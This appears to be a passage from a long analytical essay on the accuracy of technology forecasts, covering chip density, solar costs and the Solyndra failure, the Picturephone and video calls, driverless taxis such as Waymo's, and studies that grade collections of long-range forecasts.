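
Transistor counts have kept rising, but density, the number of transistors in a given area, now grows less with each generation of chips. ITRS's *System Drivers Abstract* (2013) reported that density in actual products had grown only 1.6-fold per generation since 2007, compared with the traditional twofold. With a generation every two years, density doubles about every three years. ITRS expected generations to take three years from 2019, which would lengthen the doubling time to more than four years.

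The latest gain was smaller still. TSMC began volume production of its 2 nm generation in late 2025, about two years after the main version of its 3 nm generation, and reports that chip density rose by a little over 15%. At that pace, density would double in about ten years.

Chip makers have partly made up for this with larger products. Nvidia's leading graphics processor had 3 billion transistors in 2010, and its Rubin processor for AI, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, not far off the old pace. But Rubin joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the doubling time per piece is about 2.8 years. The accuracy of a 2010 forecast of "transistors per chip" therefore depends on whether "chip" means the package or the piece of silicon.

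## Solar power, where costs kept falling and the favoured cell type lost

The price of solar power is easier to define than the number of transistors on a chip. A solar module, or panel, is a set of connected cells that turn sunlight into electricity. Makers price modules per watt of power they can produce in strong sun, whatever the type of cell.

The solar industry's technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026), gives an average module price of 9 cents per watt at the end of 2025. It reports that the price has fallen 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments since 1976. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the fall at 26.7%, and Lafond and colleagues estimated 23% from older data.

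The decline has been uneven. Prices strayed far from the long-run trend between 2003 and 2012, dropped steeply in 2023 and 2024 when factories could make far more modules than buyers wanted, and rose by about a cent per watt in 2025. The technology kept changing too, and in 2024 a newer silicon cell design, TOPCon, overtook the older PERC design in market share. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) consider solar costs predictable even though the innovations behind them are not.

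Modules are only part of the cost of a solar plant. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that the remaining costs, which include other equipment, permits and installation, have fallen about as fast as module costs, by roughly 12% a year.

### Why energy modellers expected slower progress

Governments rely heavily on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, or 23% over the decade, and no projection reached 6% a year. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade.

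Modellers call these figures projections because they depend on assumed policies. But even the scenarios with the strictest climate policies and the fastest technical progress had costs well above the real ones, so weak assumed policies do not explain the error. Avoiding the error did not require hindsight, because a forecast that other researchers published in 2010, using only Wright's law, came far closer to the 2020 cost.

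Many of the modellers used Wright's law too, but added limits. In their models, cheaper solar power leads to more building, which makes solar power cheaper still. A program that searches for the cheapest energy system over several decades would therefore build solar plants at an impossible speed. To prevent this, modellers set a floor below which the simulated cost could not fall and a cap on how fast capacity could grow.

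The growth cap also keeps projected costs high, because it reduces the number of doublings. At 26% per doubling, five doublings cut the cost by 78%, while two cut it by only 45%. Both limits make solar power look more expensive and less common, so their errors do not cancel. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below the cost floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such floors.

The minimum cost Baumgärtner expects for onshore wind has better support. He and Farmer, a co-author of Way and colleagues' paper, split the cost of wind power into its parts. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. They expect the total to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour (MWh). It is thus reasonable to assume a minimum cost when cost records show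 which part has stopped getting cheaper.

Official scenarios also included far too little new solar capacity. In 2018 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, published a baseline scenario in which yearly solar additions fell to about 90 gigawatts (GW) by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025, by the IEA's count in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Not all of the agency's revisions have been upward, however. In October 2025 it lowered its forecast for solar growth through 2030, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

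Modellers have partly caught up. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared around 570 scenarios from 13 models with their own forecasts and found that 85% still put solar costs above their own median forecast. Most of the gap came from outdated starting costs and disappeared when they corrected for these. *The future arrived early*, in pv magazine, describes a review of 40 studies, most of which put the cost of large solar plants in 2050 at $160 to $630 per kilowatt. The average today is already about $500, but it would have to fall by a further two-thirds to reach the bottom of that range, so the title somewhat overstates the case.

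### Silicon and thin film

Most solar cells are made of crystalline silicon. Manufacturers purify silicon into polysilicon, grow it into crystals and saw these into wafers. To make a thin-film cell, they coat a surface such as glass with a very thin layer of semiconductor, commonly cadmium telluride or CIGS, a compound of copper, indium, gallium and selenium. Thin film needs little expensive material but has usually been less efficient. According to Scientific American's *How Solyndra's Failure Promises a Brighter Future for Solar Power*, factory-made CIGS panels turned at most 13% of sunlight into electricity, while conventional silicon cells managed nearly 20%.

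In the mid-2000s, demand for solar panels outgrew the supply of polysilicon. The spot price (the price for immediate delivery) ranged from about $25 to $460 per kilogram between 2003 and mid-2009, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011). It estimates that silicon modules use 6.5 grams of polysilicon per watt, so at spot prices the polysilicon cost between about 16 cents and $3 per watt.

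Forecasters and investors favoured thin film. The research firm iSuppli expected thin film's market share to rise from 5% in 2007 to 20% in 2010, according to PV Tech's *Polysilicon shortages will spur thin film CAGR of 70 percent through 2010*. In July 2008, Lux Research forecast a 28% share and $19.7 billion in sales by 2012, according to Semiconductor Today's *Thin film to take 28% of PV market by 2012* (2008). Lux put the manufacturing cost of cadmium telluride modules at less than a third of that of crystalline silicon and expected electricity companies to prefer thin film. By the end of 2009, thin-film startups had raised nearly $3 billion from private investors, according to Greentech Media.

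| Year | Forecast thin-film share | Reported thin-film share |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | | 18% |
| 2010 | 20% (iSuppli) | between about 10% and 26% |
| 2011 | | 11% |
| 2012 | 28% (Lux Research) | |
| 2025 | | about 2% |

The shares for 2009 and 2011 come from Greentech Media, and the latest comes from ITRPV. For 2010, Scientific American gives crystalline silicon nearly 90% of the market, but the Congressional Research Service gives it 74%, which would make iSuppli's forecast look reasonable. Lux's forecast may refer to revenue, while the other figures mostly count capacity. These differences don't explain the gap between a forecast of 28% and the technology's current share of about 2%.

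Thin-film shipments kept growing, from 2 GW in 2009 to 3.7 GW in 2011 and about 14 GW in 2025, based on a 2% share of the 706 GW the industry shipped that year. Thin film's share fell because silicon grew much faster.

Lux had foreseen much of this. In March 2008 it assessed 133 polysilicon construction projects and concluded that the shortage would last into 2010, according to Seed Daily. It also expected a surplus of modules from 2009. But it thought silicon makers would suffer from the surplus while thin film took business from them, according to Semiconductor Digest. The silicon shortage ended sooner than Lux expected. Physics Today's *Changing future for the solar cell industry* (2009) was relaying news of a glut by February 2009.

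Lux was also right that most of the roughly 100 thin-film developers would fail and that only one or two would match the success of First Solar, the leading maker of cadmium telluride modules. In 2011, First Solar was making modules for 73 cents per watt, less than silicon modules cost. Lux expected prices to fall but was wrong about which design would benefit.

### Solyndra

Solyndra, a Californian company founded in 2005, put CIGS film inside glass tubes that could catch light from many angles, including light reflected off the roof. Wind passed between the tubes, so installers could lay the panels flat without heavy supports. The founder, Chris Gronet, promised to halve the cost of installation. But the tubes were hard to make and ship, and they turned only about 10% of sunlight into electricity.

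In September 2009 the US Department of Energy approved its first loan guarantee for a renewable energy project, $535 million for a Solyndra factory. Two years later Solyndra laid off 1,100 employees and filed for bankruptcy. Taxpayers lost more than $500 million, according to the department's Office of Inspector General (*The Department of Energy’s Loan Guarantee to Solyndra, Inc*, 2015).

By then polysilicon had sold for as little as $50 per kilogram. Silicon modules cost about $1.20 per watt and Solyndra's cost more than $3, according to Scientific American. At 6.5 grams of polysilicon per watt, a price drop from $450 to $50 per kilogram saves $2.60 per watt. That is more than the $1.80 difference between $1.20 and $3, although silicon module makers who had bought under long-term contracts would have saved less.

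Solyndra's failure had other causes besides cheap silicon. The Department of Energy's Inspector General found that the company had given the department misleading information and that officials had missed warning signs. The department told Congress that European countries had cut their subsidies while China was investing heavily in its own manufacturers. But accurate information from Solyndra would not have made a $3 module competitive, and the department approved the loan guarantee seven months after the reports of a silicon glut.

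Solyndra's backers were right that solar power would get much cheaper, but falling prices hurt the thin-film company they had funded. Silicon modules had more than 80% of the market in 2008, so the average price could hardly keep falling for long unless they became cheaper or thin film replaced them within a few years. The high price of polysilicon encouraged investors to fund thin-film startups, but it also encouraged chemical companies to build polysilicon plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Market Dynamics That May Have Contributed to Solyndra's Bankruptcy* describes how the new plants then brought the price down.

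A new solar design had to beat its competitors' future prices. At the long-run rate of decline, 12% a year, an investor in 2009 should have expected modules to be about a third cheaper by 2012 and 72% cheaper by 2019. Solyndra had instead compared itself with silicon at the height of a shortage. People who only wanted cheap solar power did not need to pick a design, and they gained from the price fall that ruined the company. The Energy Department depended more on which design succeeded, because thin-film makers received $1.1 billion of the nearly $1.3 billion it lent to solar manufacturers.

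The cost trend also gave no indication of which country would lead. By 2011 Chinese companies made roughly half of the world's solar cells and modules. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that Chinese modules cost about a sixth as much as modules in protected markets such as Japan. Wright's law describes percentage falls, so the comparison belongs on a logarithmic scale, where a sixfold fall is about a fifth of the 10,000-fold fall in solar costs since 1957. They also calculate that China accounts for only 0.05% of the total fall, but this figure is misleading because it is measured in dollars, and most of the dollar decline came early, when solar power was extremely expensive.

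### How much solar power there will be in 2050

Costs do not settle how much solar power people will build. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, in which growth is fast at first and slows as the market fills. In the simplest version:

yearly growth rate = k × (1 − current output ÷ ceiling)

Here k is the growth rate at the start, and the ceiling is the output at which growth stops. If k is 30% and solar output is at 2% of its ceiling, the formula gives growth of 29.4% a year. If the ceiling is ten times higher, it gives 29.9%. Normal variation in yearly data would hide that difference, so we can learn very little about the ceiling from early growth.

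Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, used the histories of 120 mature technologies to forecast solar output with a modified S-curve. He estimates that solar power has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling. His median forecast for 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. In 2024 the world generated 31 PWh of electricity, including 1.9 PWh from solar. The model uses only past growth, not costs, competition or demand for energy, which helps to explain why the range extends to 470.

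Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues project much less solar power than Wagenvoort does in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth based on historical national experience* (2026). They model growth country by country and allow for bursts after policy changes. In their median projection, solar supplies 21% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a 90% range of 10% to 47%. Even if total generation doubles to 62 PWh, their median would be only 13 PWh, the bottom of Wagenvoort's range, and their 95th percentile would be 29 PWh, well below his median.

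Hindcasts do not show conclusively which forecast is better. With data up to 2015, Jakhmola and colleagues' model projected a 4.8% solar share for 2023, close to the actual 5.3%. Extending exponential growth gave 12%, and an ordinary S-curve gave 1.5%. The model's result is good over eight years, but 2050 is much further away. Wagenvoort tested his method over longer periods and found that even early forecasts were typically within a factor of two. However, his sample consists of technologies that succeeded, and he had to widen his ranges because the original ones were too narrow.

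Cost forecasts for 2050 also have wide ranges. Way and colleagues give a 95% range of $2 to $40 per MWh, a factor of 20, if the world moves quickly to clean energy. But Baumgärtner and Farmer's median cost forecasts are fairly close, at $8 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law, while the two medians for solar output differ about sixfold. The top of the cost range is also close to the typical cost of electricity from large solar plants today, about €40 per MWh in Philipps and Warmuth's report. An electricity company can therefore plan on solar power staying cheap, but it cannot tell from these forecasts how much grid and storage capacity to build for it.

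## Video calls and driverless cars, and the routes by which they reached users

An electricity company knows that solar power will reach its customers through the grid, but the companies that promised video calls and driverless cars had to guess how people would come to use them. Their forecasts could be wrong about the date, the supplier or the form (the product's design and how people get access to it).

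### The Picturephone

A cartoon in the British magazine Punch showed a video telephone in 1878, two years after Bell patented the telephone. AT&T exhibited a working one, the Picturephone, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*.

AT&T's leaders expected Picturephone use to grow rapidly. In 1968 the chairman, H. I. Romnes, predicted "very considerable use within less than ten years", a remark reprinted in Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)*. A year later Julius Molnar, a senior executive at AT&T's research arm, predicted in Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future* that the Picturephone would displace existing means of communication before 2000, reduce shopping and business trips, and lessen the need for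 dense cities.

Commercial service began in Pittsburgh in the summer of 1970 with 38 sets at eight companies. A set cost $160 a month, including 30 minutes of calls, according to BizTech Magazine (2017). New York was supposed to join the launch but withdrew because of problems with its telephone network, according to TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020).

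AT&T forecast 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives a lower forecast of 50,000 sets in 25 cities for 1975. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets, fewer than it started with. Subscriber numbers never rose much above 500 nationwide, so even the lower forecast was about 100 times too high. AT&T stopped marketing the service nationally in 1973, after spending about $500 million on the technology.

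The Picturephone service used a lot of equipment to produce a black-and-white image about five inches across. A voice call needed one pair of telephone wires, while a Picturephone call needed three pairs, with a device about every mile to correct the video signal. *The Picturephone System* (Baird, Dorros and colleagues, 1971) describes how longer-distance calls would travel as a digital stream of about 6.3 megabits per second (Mb/s).

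Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, argued in 1992 that a lack of demand for video calls, rather than technology or cost, explained the failure. He also thought that big companies distort their market research once managers have committed to a product. NYU's *The PicturePhone* describes his informal polls, in which some people wanted to see the other caller but almost nobody wanted to be seen.

Noll's explanation cannot be complete, since people later made video calls in enormous numbers. Another obstacle was that a Picturephone was useful only if the other person had one. If people call owners and non-owners alike, the share of calls that can include video is the square of the share of people who own a set. That is one call in 10,000 if 1% of people own a set, and 64% of calls if 80% do. AT&T tried to get around this by selling first to large companies, whose offices often call each other,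 but few of them wanted more than a trial.

### How video calls became common

AT&T tried again in 1992 with a $1,500 colour videophone that used ordinary telephone lines, but it failed too. Wiegand and Sullivan report in *The picturephone is here. Really* that many companies bought expensive videoconferencing systems in the 1990s but typically left them unused.

Video calls eventually spread without a dedicated telephone. By the mid-2000s many people already owned computers with cameras and internet connections, which they had bought for other reasons, so they needed only software to make video calls. Skype launched in 2003 and soon added video, and Apple introduced FaceTime on the iPhone in 2010.

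The pandemic then made video calls routine for work and school. In *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist* (Young, 2020), the historian Andrew Meade McGee argues that people often adopt such technology widely only after a disruption. A forecaster could not have predicted from cost trends when that disruption would come.

The underlying trends in bandwidth, processing and cameras did hold:

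- **Bandwidth.** In 1998 the web researcher Jakob Nielsen observed that the fastest home connections had sped up by about 50% a year since 1984, when a modem carried 300 bits a second. Extending that trend gives 1 Mb/s by about 2004.
- **Processing.** As transistor counts rose, cheap chips became able to compress video. Bell's engineers were already studying how to send only the parts of a picture that changed. A high-definition colour call now needs roughly 1.2 Mb/s, about a fifth of the Picturephone's digital rate.
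- **Cameras.** A Kyocera video phone of 1999 had a 110,000-pixel camera and sent two images a second. The iPhone 4's front camera recorded about 300,000 pixels at 30 images a second in 2010.

A forecaster in 1998 could therefore have estimated when video calls would become cheap. Demand was harder to judge, even once the calls were free. Kelly used Skype to talk to his daughter in Shanghai 45 years after he saw the Picturephone at the World's Fair. But he wrote in The Technium's *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent* that video calling had not become common and might never go beyond occasional use.

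Some forecasters came closer to predicting the form video calls would take. In 1992 the lawyer Peter Huber endorsed the view that the telephone, television and computer were merging into a single "telecomputer", according to a record kept by Elon University. In *Prospects for video telephony*, Kraut and Fish (1995) replied to Noll that the technical barriers were falling, and correctly predicted that people at home would mostly use video for routine social calls.

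A telephone company that planned on AT&T's forecasts would have installed wires and video switches for customers who never came. Digital long-distance lines were a safer investment, because Bell was developing them for many kinds of traffic. Regulators who relied on the same forecasts would have prepared to set prices for a telephone company's video service, but when video calls became common, many were free and software and device companies supplied them.

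### What companies forecast for driverless cars

Between 2012 and 2019, technology companies and carmakers often promised driverless vehicles by specific dates. Some expected to sell the cars to private owners, and others expected to run them as taxis.

| Forecast | Expected form | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Not specified | Volunteers in Phoenix got rides in 2017 with an employee at the wheel. Driverless rides opened to the public there in 2020 |
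| Nissan, 2013: several affordable models by 2020 | Privately owned cars | In 2020 its cars still needed a driver's supervision |
| Daimler, 2014: self-driving on motorways by 2025 | Lorries with a driver on board | Aurora, another company, began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025 |
| Ford, 2016: large numbers of cars without steering wheels in 2021 | Taxis | Its driverless-car venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
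| Lyft, 2016: most of its rides will be driverless by 2021 | Taxis | It sold its driverless-car unit in 2021 |
| General Motors, 2017: launch at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Taxis | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022. GM stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars in two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Taxis | It had several thousand cars in 2026 |
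| Tesla, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Mostly customers' own cars | It began paid rides in Austin in 2025, with an employee on board |

Companies had a reason to forecast early dates, which helped them attract investors, engineers and partners. The accuracy of a forecast also depends on how its wording is read. Google's was arguably right if a ride with an employee at the wheel counts, but far too early if it means a service that anyone could use with no employee at the wheel.

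### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, was operating in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). By then its cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

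Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. With the other cities, the total is at least 3,600, less than a fifth of the 20,000 Jaguars in the 2018 forecast.

California's regulator provides firmer figures for rides. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If Waymo's cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 90,000 a day. The title of Herger's post raises the possibility of 4 million trips a month, or about 130,000 a day. Both figures are far below a million a day.

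The service is also expensive to run. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo is still expanding, and in October it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

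### Date, form and supplier

| | Video calls | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Date | AT&T expected a million subscribers by 1980. Mass use came after 2010 | Most companies expected large services between 2019 and 2021. The first public driverless taxi service opened in 2020 and stayed small for several years |
| Form | AT&T expected a dedicated telephone on special wiring. People used software on devices they already owned | Nissan and Tesla expected private cars. Ford, GM, Lyft and Waymo correctly expected taxis to come first |
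| Supplier | AT&T expected to provide the service. Skype, Apple, Zoom and others did | Ford, GM and Lyft expected to run their own driverless fleets and gave up. Waymo succeeded |

AT&T was wrong about the date, the form and the supplier. The driverless-car companies mostly got the date wrong, but by 2016 several of them had the form right. Ford and GM knew the form but still paid for years of development before the business could support itself. The obvious guess for the supplier in 2012 would have been Google, then the best-known developer, and that guess would have been a good one in the United States.

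A technology can also reach users through a company that doesn't make it. Uber failed to build driverless cars and sold the unit working on them in 2020, but passengers in Austin and Atlanta now order Waymo cars through Uber's app.

### Writing rules for the wrong car

California's motor-vehicle department had to write rules before anyone knew what form driverless cars would take. Its December 2015 draft required every self-driving car to carry a licensed driver ready to take over. That suited a privately owned car with a steering wheel, but it would have outlawed the taxi service that Waymo now runs. From April 2018, the department let companies apply for permits to operate cars without anyone at the wheel.

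A taxi fleet also raises questions that rarely arise with private cars. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was sending cars to prepare new areas. A traffic planner who counted only passenger trips would miss almost half of Waymo's driving. Remote staff also helped the cars about four times per 100 rides, so regulators need rules for those workers too.

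One company's decision can affect a whole fleet at once. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and rides in California fell during the summer. A city that relied on driverless cars to replace buses would need a plan for days when the operator withdraws them.

A forecast that gets a technology's form right can still lead to bad decisions if it gets the date wrong. Lyft's president also predicted in 2016 that private car ownership would all but end in major American cities by 2025. A city that planned around his prediction would have built too little parking and perhaps put off investment in public transport.

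### A forecast that named the route and the date

In December 2024, Waymo announced that it would open a driverless taxi service in Miami in 2026, through its own app. It accepted its first public riders there in January 2026, and by September it had more than 200 cars in the city, according to estimates reported by Herger. The forecast was right about the year, the city, the form of the service and the company providing it.

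Waymo's announcement was closer to a schedule than to a prediction about an unfinished technology. Waymo was looking only 13 months ahead, and it decided for itself when to open. It was already running the same kind of service in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Florida law allowed cars without a human driver.

Control over the launch was not enough to make a forecast reliable. Waymo also controlled its plans in 2018, when it forecast a fleet of up to 20,000 Jaguars, but it had not yet opened a service to the public without employees at the wheel, so it had to guess how long the remaining engineering would take.

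The law could also keep a working service from reaching users. In March 2025 Waymo announced that it would open in Washington, D.C., in 2026. The city's rules still required a human driver at the time, and Washington was not among Waymo's 14 cities in September 2026.

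## What scored collections of long-range forecasts show

The Picturephone and the driverless taxi are well known partly because forecasts about them were far off, so they cannot show how often forecasts fail. Measuring that requires grading every forecast in a set of old ones, including the dull ones. A few researchers have done this for long-range forecasts.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Experts predicted developments in their own field no better than anyone else did. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

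### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half of these forecasts were good and timely. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in eight other fields were less than about 50% correct.

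Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the grading in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). Eight experts from industry and universities independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the writers had been thinking). Albright counted forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower as right, and about 45 met that standard.

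Albright thinks computing forecasts did well because they followed steady trends. Computers and communications equipment were already becoming cheaper and more capable in 1967, and the improvement continued.

The best and worst ratings partly support him. Two of the four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers". The four worst included two forecasts of human hibernation, one for hours or days and one for months or years. Broad wording was not enough to make these come true, since "human hibernation" is about as broad as "business use of computers" and names no method, but had no trend behind it. Another of the best-rated forecasts, direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, was quite specific about the route to users.

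Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better result. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, although the book says it does not try to predict any particular aspect of the future.

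He finds support in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which the book calls even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 are probabilities of 17% to 83%, so each innovation on the main list should have had a chance above 83%. This assumes that the two lists don't overlap in probability. But even if Kahn and Wiener meant only a 65–90% chance for each item on the main list, they were overconfident.

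### Military forecasts for 2020

The forecasts scored in Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, did much better. Kott and Perconti, both senior figures at the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Nearly all the forecasts were for 2020. Ten senior Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each forecast, and the average was 0.76.

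Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technologies, such as weapons, vehicles and armour. The physical group could not have achieved a perfect score, because it included contradictory forecasts about whether aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns. But the gap matches Albright's result for forecasts from a different generation.

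The bar for these scores was fairly low. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in experimental use. A 1950 forecast of video telephones by 1970 would therefore be entirely true, since AT&T was renting out Picturephones by then, even though hardly anyone wanted one. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because whether a weapon is adopted depends on politics as well as technology. But the standard leaves out two of the four parts of a path, the leading organisation and the route to users.

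Kott and Perconti also judged for themselves whether each forecast named a direction of research that had made significant progress and was still attracting investment. They found that 72 of the 81 forecasts, or 89%, did. A forecast about a weapon could pass this test even if engineers had been improving the weapon for 25 years without finishing it. Forecasters also lost no marks for omitting important technologies, which Kott and Perconti consider a serious limitation.

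### Forecasts with dates

Grading is stricter when an event has to happen near the predicted date. Open Philanthropy commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), for which analysts at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, and they covered subjects such as population and the economy as well as technology. The analysts found enough evidence to grade 435 of them.

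A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Among technology forecasts, 37% succeeded.

| Method | Forecasts | Happened at any date | Happened near the predicted date | Average miss, if it happened |
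|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends in numerical data | 80 | 68% | 48% | 5 years |
| Trends judged without a numerical model | 37 | 70% | 41% | 7 years |
| Models | 109 | 59% | 38% | 5 years |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 52% | 30% | 7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 36% | 16% | 10 years |

The average misses leave out 12 forecasts that were wrong by more than 23 years.

Numerical trend forecasts succeeded three times as often as expert forecasts, but the gap may not be due to method alone, because the two groups also differ in subject and period. Half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations document on population, and nearly all the expert forecasts came from a 1964 RAND Corporation report.

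Two NASA documents from the 1970s offer a closer comparison. *Outlook for Space* used numerical trends, and 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded (68%). *A Forecast of Space Technology* used less formal trend analysis, and 15 of 37 forecasts succeeded (41%). However, the samples are small, and the analysts had to use at least moderate interpretation for 79% of the forecasts in *Outlook for Space*, compared with about 44% in the other document.

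Mullins concludes that the forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. But an event that has not happened has no date to compare with the forecast, and 187 of the 435 forecasts had no such date. Many of these were presumably too early, like Nissan's forecast of affordable driverless cars by 2020, so the full set probably leaned towards optimism.

Success rates were also about the same for short and long horizons, but the grading rule helps to explain this. It allows a seven-year window for a 10-year forecast and a 19-year window for a 30-year one. An appendix calculates how often a random guess would land in the window:

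| Years ahead | Forecasts that succeeded | Random guesses that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 12% |
| 11 to 20 | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 | 36% | 23% to 38% |

Ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guesses, but forecasts for more than 20 years ahead may have done little better than guesses. The baseline for guesses is crude because it assumes that an event is equally likely in each of 59 years. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser says he does not find this baseline convincing.

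The study's claim that every method beat guessing is also too strong. Expert opinion scored below the overall guessing rate of 21%, and the statistical test showed only that the shortfall could be due to chance. Kott and Perconti report that in an earlier study by the same company, which used the same 30% rule, 14% of technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded. The difference between 14% and 37% suggests that the choice of documents strongly affects the success rate.

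### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, so their fame did not depend on having predicted correctly. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and, with contractors, scored hundreds of forecasts. Of the forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%.

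*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) calls this respectable for writers who made little effort to weigh the evidence. Arb also rated each forecast's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient forecast with no trend behind it. These ratings are debatable. Karnofsky, for example, disagreed when Arb lowered its rating of one Clarke forecast to 3 after he had drafted his article.

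Assessments of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts differ much more. Admirers credit him with 86% accuracy on a list of his forecasts from Wikipedia, but a strict reading of the same list gives 7%. Karnofsky rates his record between "mediocre" and "fine" and considers his forecasts too aggressive overall.

Kurzweil relies heavily on trends, so his failures also show how trend forecasting can go wrong. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that human life spans were growing by almost half a year per year and that within a decade they would be growing by more than a year per year. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year. He overstated the current rate and then assumed it would accelerate.

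### How much of the difference survives

None of these studies sorted its forecasts into trends and paths, so they support Kelly's distinction only indirectly. Path forecasts would also fail more often than trend forecasts for reasons unrelated to technology.

A detailed claim can never be more probable than a vaguer claim that it implies. For example, "solar power will be cheap by 2020" is at least as likely as "thin-film solar power will be cheap by 2020". In the Bryce sample, 248 of the forecast events happened at some point, but only 152 happened near the predicted date, so requiring roughly the right date removed 39% of the successes. This is enough reason for caution if a company's plan depends on the right date, design and supplier. But it does not show that designs and suppliers are harder to predict than costs when the questions are equally demanding.

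Graders can also be generous to vague claims. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It could have come true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 leaves much less room for interpretation.

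This objection applies less to numerical trend forecasts than to claims such as "pervasive business use of computers", because a number is harder to reinterpret afterwards. Vague wording also did not guarantee a good score. The RAND report contained some of the vaguest forecasts in the Bryce sample, and only 16% of its forecasts succeeded.

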